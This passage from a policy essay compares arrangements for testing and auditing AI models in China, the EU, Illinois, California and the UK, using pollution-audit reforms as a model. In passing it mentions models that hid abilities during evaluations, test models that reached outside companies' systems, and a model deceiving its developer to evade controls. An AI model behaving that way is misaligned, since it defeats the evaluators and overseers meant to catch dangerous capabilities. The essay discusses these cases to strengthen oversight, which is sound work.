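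A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and withheld information, and that the FAA had supervised the company far too weakly. The committee also disclosed a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

An outside tester might not have found the fault either, since outsiders would have known less about the software. Congress kept the arrangement but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's engineers could copy that rule. The rule would help more if the developer also could not punish those engineers for a bad result.

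### China separates environmental assessors from officials

China's environmental assessments had a different conflict of interest. Before a company builds a factory or a road, an assessor writes a report on the likely damage, and the environmental authority approves or rejects the report. Some assessors belonged to these authorities, so a company could hire an assessor whose parent body would decide whether to approve the report.

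In March 2015, the environment minister, Chen Jining, promised to stop agencies from making money illegally through their ties to officials (Zheng, *Review agencies face tighter controls*, 2015). Two weeks later, his ministry set deadlines for separation (Xinhua, *China's environment watchdog to exit from evaluation services*, 2015). Eight organisations directly under the ministry had to stop selling assessments by the end of the year. Most others had until June 2016, and those under city and county authorities in western China had until the end of 2016.

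A 2015 ministry rule also barred senior officials and their close relatives from recommending assessors to a project's owner or holding a stake in an assessment business. The wider policy applied beyond environmental assessments. In the southern city of Meizhou, for example, the local plan required all approving departments to cut their ties with such intermediaries by June 2016.

These reforms left the other conflict in place. The ministry's 2015 rules required assessors to hold one of two grades of licence, but the company seeking approval for a project still hired them. At the end of 2018, China's legislature abolished the licence and let companies with the necessary skills write their own reports. Since 2021 the criminal law has expressly covered deliberately false environmental assessments, so the state now relies more on punishing false reports afterwards.

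AI filings could have both conflicts. The student start-up would pay its agent, and some agents hint that they know how to speed up exchanges with officials. Nobody has shown that these hints reflect improper ties. Still, the Interim Measures have no rule like the environment ministry's ban on officials recommending assessors or investing in them, and such a rule would cost almost nothing.

The environment ministry also changed how officials choose whom to inspect. A 2015 plan made random selection the main method for routine inspections by city and county offices, with every polluter in the draw. Inspections prompted by special campaigns or complaints stayed outside it. The CAC could use the same method to choose which of the 1,245 filed AI services to retest. If it drew 10 per cent each year, it would retest about 125, and no provider could be sure of being left out.

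### Accredited testers of computer systems

China already has an accredited testing industry for ordinary computer systems, under a scheme called multi-level protection. The *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), a joint order by the police ministry and other agencies, translated by DigiChina, sets out the scheme's basic rules. It puts the police in charge of supervision and requires operators to sort their own systems into five levels, based on how important each system is and how much harm its failure would do.

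A level 3 system needs an outside test at least once a year, and a level 4 system needs one every six months. The operator chooses the testing body from those that meet the official conditions. The body must be Chinese-owned, employ only Chinese citizens and have at least two years' experience. These conditions protect state secrets more than they shield the tester from pressure by the operator.

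Rules that the police ministry issued in 2018 went further by barring testing bodies from selling security products or building security systems for others. They also allowed the authorities to withdraw recognition from bodies that seriously broke the rules. A similar ban would be useful for AI, where a firm such as RealAI sells both attack tests and filters. Testers also follow a national standard from 2019, so two bodies that examine the same system should at least use the same method.

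In a related scheme, the State Cryptography Administration's rules have required bodies that test commercial encryption to hold a licence since November 2023. To get one, a body must have suitable staff and equipment, and a management system that ensures independent and impartial testing.

Even so, the operator of a computer system selects its tester and normally pays the fee. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, had standard methods to follow and risked losing their licences, yet many reported false readings. The licences alone are therefore little evidence that Chinese cybersecurity reports are true, though this doesn't mean the reports are false. Checking them would require retesting a random sample of the systems.

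The police may be able to do this. New inspection rules, in force since 1 October 2026, let them check online how network operators carry out their security duties (Mok, 2026, *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security*). If inspectors compared their findings with the tester's latest report on the same system, they could assess the tester's work as well as the operator's.

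### Can anyone repeat a safety test?

Gujarat's colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same technology. Two honest AI testers, however, can disagree because they use different judging models, and the Tongji study found that some of these miss far more bad answers than others. A repeat checker with a good judging model might accuse the first tester of fraud when that tester had only used a worse model.

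Testers can reduce this problem by keeping every question and answer. The repeat checker could then make three comparisons:

- Mark the stored answers again, to see whether the first tester marked them fairly.
- Put the same questions to the same model, to see whether the stored answers are genuine.
- Ask new questions on the same risks, to see whether the first set was too easy.

Chance explains some of the remaining difference. If a chatbot answers 8 per cent of questions unsafely, two random samples of 1,000 questions will differ by more than 25 unsafe answers only about 4 per cent of the time, so a gap of 60 would need another explanation.

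Models also change, sometimes within the ten days that typically separated an audit from its repeat check in Gujarat. But a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, which is not possible with smoke from a chimney. The developer could store the tested version, including the filter and the instructions that shape its answers, and give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A checker could then test the same version months later on the developer's computers, without taking the weights away.

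A provider could also cheat by submitting a cautious model for the test and offering the public a different one. An inspector who compared the live model's fingerprint with the stored code would notice the switch.

### Which remedies would work for large models?

Pooled pay should transfer most easily, because it doesn't depend on testers agreeing about what is safe. China is completing about 600 new filings a year. If an independent test cost ¥100,000 and a checker repeated one in five at the same price, the fund would need ¥72 million a year, or ¥120,000 per filing. That is more than the ¥80,000 the most expensive agent quoted the students for help with a filing, so the fund could charge small firms less and large ones more. The tester would get the same fee whether the model passed or failed, so it wouldn't have the incentive that refunds give filing agents.

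The fee has to cover the cost of the work. Gujarat's central fund paid almost twice the usual price for pollution audits. A cheap AI test would encourage the same shortcuts as a cheap pollution audit. A tester paid ¥20,000 for marking that costs ¥50,000 would have to reuse old questions, rely on a poor judging model or lose money.

Random assignment is harder because it needs several competent testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. China could probably find enough institutes and vendors for the ordinary filing test, which mainly requires good questions and careful marking. The regulator would have to accredit them first and exclude each developer's competitors from its draw, so that Baidu never tested ByteDance's model.

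Very few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If only three could do it and two of them built their own models, a lottery that excluded testers with a conflict of interest would have only one entrant. The regulator could appoint that tester and pay it from the fund. The developer would then no longer choose its tester, but the tester's mistakes would be hard to catch because nobody else could easily repeat the work.

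Repeat checks should work for the filing test if providers store the answers and the model. If a checker repeated one test in five, a tester who falsified ten reports would have about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). The CAC could also look for suspicious patterns in the reports it already receives, as the Gujarat researchers did with readings just below the limit. If many scores fell at 90 or 91 per cent, officials would know where to check first, though the pattern would not prove cheating, since some developers may stop improving a model once it passes.

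The reward for accuracy is the least suitable of the four for AI testing. In Gujarat, a reading far from the repeat check was probably wrong. But an AI tester who finds a new way to jailbreak a model will disagree with a checker who missed it, so a bonus for agreement would penalise the better tester. Such a bonus could still work for marking answers to fixed questions. For attack tests, the fund could pay a bonus for each serious fault that a second tester can reproduce from the first tester's notes.

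None of these remedies helps if officials ignore the result. Gujarat's factories cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. More truthful scores on the filing test could change what developers do, because a low score can block a launch. But the CAC would have no clear grounds to stop a launch over an alarming result on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

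## How do the EU, the US and the UK divide the work, and what speaks for each arrangement?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly started with the dangers that China's filing test leaves out. The rules below concentrate on a few very large developers and rare, severe harm. They set no pass mark for a chatbot's everyday answers, and they give the six tasks of a safety check to different people.

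| Task | EU Code of Practice | Illinois audit law | UK AI Security Institute | China's filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | EU law and the Code, with risk limits that the developer defines | State law, with a safety framework that the developer writes | The institute | TC260 |
| Building the test | Developer and outside evaluator | Developer | The institute | Provider |
| Running it | Developer and outside evaluator | Developer | The institute | Provider or an agency it hires |
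| Judging the result | Developer, though the EU's AI Office can question the verdict | Developer judges the risk, auditor judges whether it followed the rules | The institute | Provider, then the CAC |
| Paying | Normally the developer | Developer | Taxpayers | Provider |
| Enforcing | AI Office | State attorney general | Nobody | CAC |

### The EU lets developers choose their evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are dangers large enough to affect society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary. The Act still applies to developers that don't sign.

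A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must test its own model and also "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

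The best argument for this arrangement is that good evaluators are scarce and developers know who they are. A developer can bring one in while the model is still secret, under a contract that protects the model's weights, and give them time to learn how it works. If an official had to appoint the evaluator, the launch might be delayed for months, or the job might go to someone who had never tested a model of that size.

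But a developer that can choose its evaluator can also choose a lenient one. Suppose four of five qualified firms would report a certain fault and the fifth would overlook it. A developer that knows the firms well can hire the fifth every time, whereas a random draw would pick it one time in five. The exceptions add to the problem, because the developer is the first to judge whether they apply and has little reason to search hard for an evaluator it would rather not have.

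Defenders of the Code can reply that the developer must justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish a summary of its report. The summary contains only "high-level descriptions" of the results, so outsiders will rarely be able to tell a lenient evaluation from a strict one, though the AI Office can if it has staff who read the full report closely.

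The think tank interface proposed a tighter version of the second exception. Third-party assessment would be the default, and a developer would be exempt only if a four-week search produced no qualified assessor. The AI Office would also accredit assessors. The proposal would give new testing firms some certainty of having clients. This matters because the shortage of evaluators is the main reason for the exception.

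The "similarly safe" exception is harder to repair. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the test for similarity, but two models with the same scores can respond quite differently to a request for help with a pathogen, because the developer may have trained only one of them to refuse. China's registration procedure also lets a provider skip a second full test, but only when the application uses an already filed model, whereas the European exception can cover a different model.

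Even so, the European rule is stricter than the Chinese one, which lets a provider assess its model in-house without an outside evaluator. If DeepSeek signed the Code for a model with systemic risk, it would need either an outside evaluator or a reason for not having one.

### Who answers when a test goes wrong?

Outside testing also creates its own danger. In 2026, several tests that AI developers ran with an outside contractor reached the systems of real companies. In these cases, the developer supplied the model, the contractor may have set up the network meant to contain it, and the affected companies had no contract with either.

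It makes more sense for the developer to be liable to the victim. It decided to run a model with those abilities, it can usually switch the model off, and it has more money than a small testing firm. If the contractor left the network open, the developer can try to recover the loss under their contract, which gives the contractor a reason to check its settings. For this to work, the contract has to specify who controls internet access, who monitors the test and who tells the victim.

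Reporting rules may miss such cases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. If a model broke into a company during a test and copied its files, the break-in would probably not count unless it injured someone or caused more than a billion dollars in damage. It might count if the model had also deceived its own developer to get around the controls, but the definition excludes deception that the test was designed to provoke.

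*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper discussed below, proposes legal protection for people who test models in good faith, provided they follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Without protection, testers who fear a lawsuit over every experiment will run only cautious ones. The conditions matter because testers who can't be sued at all have little reason to check that the sandbox is closed.

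### Illinois makes a yearly audit compulsory

Illinois passed the first American state law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had laws on transparency and reporting. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move away from relying on what developers write about themselves.

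The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The Chinese student start-up would be far too small to be covered, whereas China's filing rules apply to it and more than 1,200 other services. Illinois will have perhaps a dozen firms to deal with, so it can demand more of each.

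From January 2028, each of these firms must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the firm decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using the model internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

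Once a year the developer must also hire a third party to audit whether it has complied. The Illinois General Assembly wrote several protections into this part of the law:

- The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in the safety of such models.
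- The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents.
- The report must describe the methods, any significant failures to comply and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The strongest point in favour of the law is that an Illinois auditor can read a company's internal records and see whether it did the risk assessment it promised. University researchers who have only a chat window can't find out how a company uses an unreleased model in its own offices.

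The main weakness is that the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test the model. The law requires a developer to describe its danger thresholds but sets no minimum for them. A company's framework could require extra safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a weapon. A model that helped with nine steps out of ten would then need no extra safeguards, and the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. China does set a numerical pass mark, but for a test that doesn't cover weapons.

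A supporter of the law can fairly reply that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be, and that a legislature that set them in 2026 would probably have got them wrong. Publication also exposes a weak framework to criticism. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, so a company that lies to its auditor runs some risk that its own engineers will tell the attorney general.

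Timing is another limitation. Before or at launch, the developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to involve any. The audit is yearly, so a company that releases a new model every two months can release six between audits, and the only compulsory check before each launch is the company's own.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The Illinois ban on result-based pay would rule out the full refund that Chinese filing agents offer, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years could lose up to $20 million in later fees over one harsh report. Gujarat limited how long an audit firm could keep a client, and auditors there still filed false reports. Illinois has no such limit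 and assigns no one to repeat part of the auditor's work.

Illinois could fix some of this without building a new system. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the law's administrative costs. The legislature could add audit fees to this charge and have the agency pay the auditors from the pooled money, as in the Gujarat experiment. Because the law covers only a few firms, the agency could also appoint the auditors.

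The penalties are low. A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest firm the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue and may be less than the price of the audit. Only the attorney general can sue. The state normally receives the redacted report, so the officials who decide whether to sue may know less than the auditor. Illinois cannot use this law to stop a launch because of a bad audit, whereas the CAC can withhold a filing number.

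### California regulates the auditors first

California took a different route with two laws that the governor approved on 9 September 2026. The first, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out the criteria and the procedure for withdrawing recognition. Developers do not have to use these auditors, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

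A developer might still pay for a voluntary audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm done by an AI model, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Suppose a company faces a $50 million claim, and evidence of a proper audit would lower its chance of losing from 40 to 30 per cent. The audit would then reduce the company's expected loss by $5 million.

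Despite that incentive, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to commission a narrow audit, or none until it is confident of the result. The law doesn't oblige the developer to publish the audit, but if a court orders the developer to hand it over, a bad report could help the person suing.

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors who check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct these audits in California. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and anyone can report their misconduct to the state. Their reports must disclose what they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access. Without these disclosures, a client could advertise a narrow audit as if it had covered more.

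Auditors cannot assess their own work. If RealAI installed a filter for a Californian client, it could not audit that filter, though it might still audit something else for the same client. China has a stricter rule that bans testers of computer systems from selling products, but it doesn't cover AI safety assessments.

The legislature weakened one protection in the bill. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The final text bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, and would know this while writing the report. Movement in the other direction is more restricted, because anyone who had significant responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit during the past 12 months may not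 work on it.

Registration is weaker evidence of an auditor's competence than a licence would be, because the state doesn't examine auditors before they register. The law requires them to be competent and to submit a description of their methods and their certificates, but the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Recognition under SB 813 would give a client better evidence, because it involves a judgement of competence.

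By December 2026 nobody had undergone a compulsory audit under any of these state laws, because their main parts start later.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois: large developers file statements and pay their share of costs |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: safety frameworks and yearly audits; California: deadline for the criteria for recognising verifiers |
| 1 January 2029 | California: register of auditors in place, unregistered auditors barred |

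### What a stricter audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more demanding kind of audit for frontier systems, which it defines as those no more than a year behind the best. The paper came from AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, and researchers from many other bodies. Auditors would check the developer's claims and also evaluate its models and practices themselves, using confidential information such as model internals, training records and staff interviews.

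They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harm such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would also examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. A model that behaves safely can become dangerous if thieves copy its weights and train it further, and testing the model's answers won't reveal that the company's security is weak.

The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current testing and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, which the paper recommends soon for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and the paper calls for research to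 make them possible.

An Illinois audit could reach level 1 or 2, depending on the auditor. The law gives the auditor broad access to documents, but the developer may forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Such restrictions make sense for model weights and recipes for weapons. If a company applied them to everything, the auditor would have to write a detailed report from memory.

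Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that an agent can't attack outside systems because it has no internet connection. If the company connected the agent to the internet in May, the conclusion would lapse at once and a new review would begin. CAICT's certificates have no such mechanism.

To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes a body that inspects them and can withdraw their accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. California's final text took the opposite approach to waiting periods.

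The proposal has drawbacks: deep audits are expensive, few people can do them, and everyone who sees the weights could leak them. The paper's answer is that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. I would also be cautious about the proposal's source.

Some of its many authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and compulsory audits would probably bring these organisations more work.

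### State evaluators and the problem of access

A state institute doesn't depend on the developer for fees and can use classified information. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine evaluation regimes in other industries to examine when the state should do the testing itself. Public bodies, or private ones that the state appoints, tend to do more of the evaluation where the risk is high and the information sensitive. But too much state involvement can make the system less efficient.

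The British and American institutes began without any legal right to see a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reports that both governments obtained voluntary commitments from the main companies to let the institutes evaluate their models. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American plan included testing before release from the start. The American institute has since become CAISI, which carried out the check of GLM-5.2 described earlier.

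With voluntary access, a company that trusts the institute may hand over an unfinished model, switch off the guardrail and lend an engineer to explain odd results, which a law can't easily compel. The institute can also start work without waiting for parliament. But the company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result may get the next model two days before launch, or not at all, and its staff know this when they write the report. CAICT has the same problem with the companies that volunteer for its test rounds.

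An institute can download an open model without the developer's help, but only once the public can too. A state needs either the developer's consent or a law to test the model earlier, when a bad result could still stop the release.

In the EU, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

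The Commission can also impose much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, while a first fine in Illinois is at most $1 million.

The AI Office holds these powers in reserve and does not routinely check models before launch. The first draft of the Code would have given it a more regular role. According to The Decoder, the draft called for independent experts to test models with systemic risk before deployment and named the AI Office as one possible tester. In the final arrangement, the developer normally picks the evaluator, and the AI Office steps in if it has doubts. In December 2026 its enforcement powers were only four months old, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

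The CAC can also inspect services that are already running, but China's best-known technical testers work for MIIT. The EU's AI Office has the authority and can hire technical experts, so expertise and decision-making should be less separated in the EU than in China.

European and British officials also have MIIT's conflict of interest, however. The European Commission wants a strong European AI industry as well as a safe one, and the UK institute belongs to the government department that promotes technology. The Commission would find it uncomfortable to judge a French developer harshly, as would the institute with a British one. A foreign developer could complain that they were biased against it. Publishing the test questions and methods, where safe, would let others check for both kinds of bias.

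### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 two American developers offered a fourth arrangement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed his own company to doing so, the news agency ANI reported. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a long period instead of visiting once a year. They could watch a model develop, see which tests the engineers dropped and notice when an unreleased model starts to do risky work inside the company. This arrangement is also faster, because the evaluator doesn't have to negotiate access again for each new model.

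An embedded evaluator could come to think like a colleague of the engineers. Someone who eats lunch with them every day, depends on them for explanations and hopes to work in the industry later will find it hard to recommend delaying a launch. The company can also end the arrangement. Unlike Boeing's certification staff, an embedded evaluator from another organisation would not be a company employee, but daily contact creates some of the same pressure.

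Developers could reduce that pressure by letting another body choose, pay and rotate the evaluators, and by giving up any right to approve what the evaluators publish. A fixed term would also help, because an evaluator whom the company can't dismiss for two years has less to fear from writing a critical report. The pledges would then resemble the stricter audits that Brundage and colleagues want. Without such terms, an embedded evaluator could end up as a well-informed consultant whose warnings only the company hears.

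It is therefore hard to say who is responsible for each of the six tasks under this arrangement. An evaluator may write and run tests or only observe, and may report to the public, a regulator or the company's board. Outsiders can check a pledge once the company has named the evaluator and published the terms.

The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 has a similar limitation. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It might spread auditing faster than legislation could, since six leading companies agreed to it at once. But it is legally unenforceable, so a signatory could hire a weak auditor, or none, without breaking the law. DeepSeek likewise faced no consequences for refusing to sign China's safety commitments.

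The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. An unenforceable promise like the accord is unlikely to count as a requirement.

### Who should write which test?

The four arrangements are easier to compare for a particular test than in general. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo from Oxford University's Martin School, concentrate on one of the six tasks, building the test. They describe four ways to organise it:

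- A state institute builds the test alone. It stays independent of developers and can use classified data, but this is expensive and does little to help private testers grow.
- The institute builds it with contracted experts. This adds specialised skill at the price of more coordination.
- Public bodies, foundations or AI companies give grants to third parties. The third parties can experiment and repeat each other's work, but nobody controls the quality as closely.
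- The AI company builds it. The company has the skill and the model, and a conflict of interest.

The memo then gives nine criteria for choosing among them, including the skills the test needs, the secrecy of the information, urgency, the incentives of the people who build the test, access to the model and cost. The table applies these six criteria to three checks that have come up repeatedly in China.

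| Criterion | Political-content test | Biological-misuse test | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Chinese law, history and language; many institutions have them | Biology and skill in drawing out a model's abilities; rare together | Knowledge of the service and its users; mostly inside the provider |
| Secrecy | Low | High for some questions | High, because of users' private conversations |
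| Urgency | Low, since tests exist | High, since few public tests of Chinese models exist | High after launch and after every major change |
| Incentives | The state has an interest in the answers | The developer would bear only part of the damage | The provider has to report the faults it finds |
| Access | The model without its guardrail | The same, before release, with the chance to retrain an open model | Live logs and complaints |
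| Cost | Low, and many testers can reuse the questions | High | Continuous, but part of running the service |

For biological misuse, most of the criteria favour a state institute working with contracted experts. The damage from an engineered pathogen would fall mainly on people who have no dealings with the developer, so the developer has too little reason to build a hard test. Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable bodies to take a larger part in such cases, but they also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much of a biological test can consist of ordinary laboratory problems, such as finding out why an experiment failed, which a university can write without a security clearance.

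Access to the model matters more here than the source of the questions. Users can retrain an open model, so the people building its test must be able to retrain it too. The memo suggests the same for some closed models because their weights might leak. It also cites research in which models prompted or trained to hide abilities did so during a test. An evaluator who gets only a version prepared by the developer may therefore measure what the developer wants the model to show. None of the arrangements above fully rules this out, but the AI Office's right to demand source code and an embedded evaluator's view of the training would both make it harder.

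The memo's case for a larger public role applies poorly to political content, because it assumes that officials want to prevent the harm in question and that the public can hold them to account. Those assumptions are weak when Chinese officials test answers about their own record. TC260 or a ministry's institute can build a test of whether an answer complies with Chinese rules, because they know the rules best. For a test of whether the answer is true, independence from the state matters more than any other criterion, and a researcher inside China would take a considerable risk by publishing one. A foreign university can build such a test at little cost and run it on any model open to the public.

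Building the test and running it are hard to separate in live monitoring. The provider has the logs and knows when the service changes, so the skill and access criteria favour the company. The incentive criterion counts against it, because every fault it finds means more work and a report to the authorities. Outsiders could define what counts as a dangerous answer and how many conversations the provider must sample, while the provider searches the logs. An embedded evaluator could then check part of the sample on the provider's computers, so that users' conversations don't leave its premises. In China, if the evaluator counted as a third party under the 2026 rules on human-like services, this would need users' clear consent or a new legal exception.
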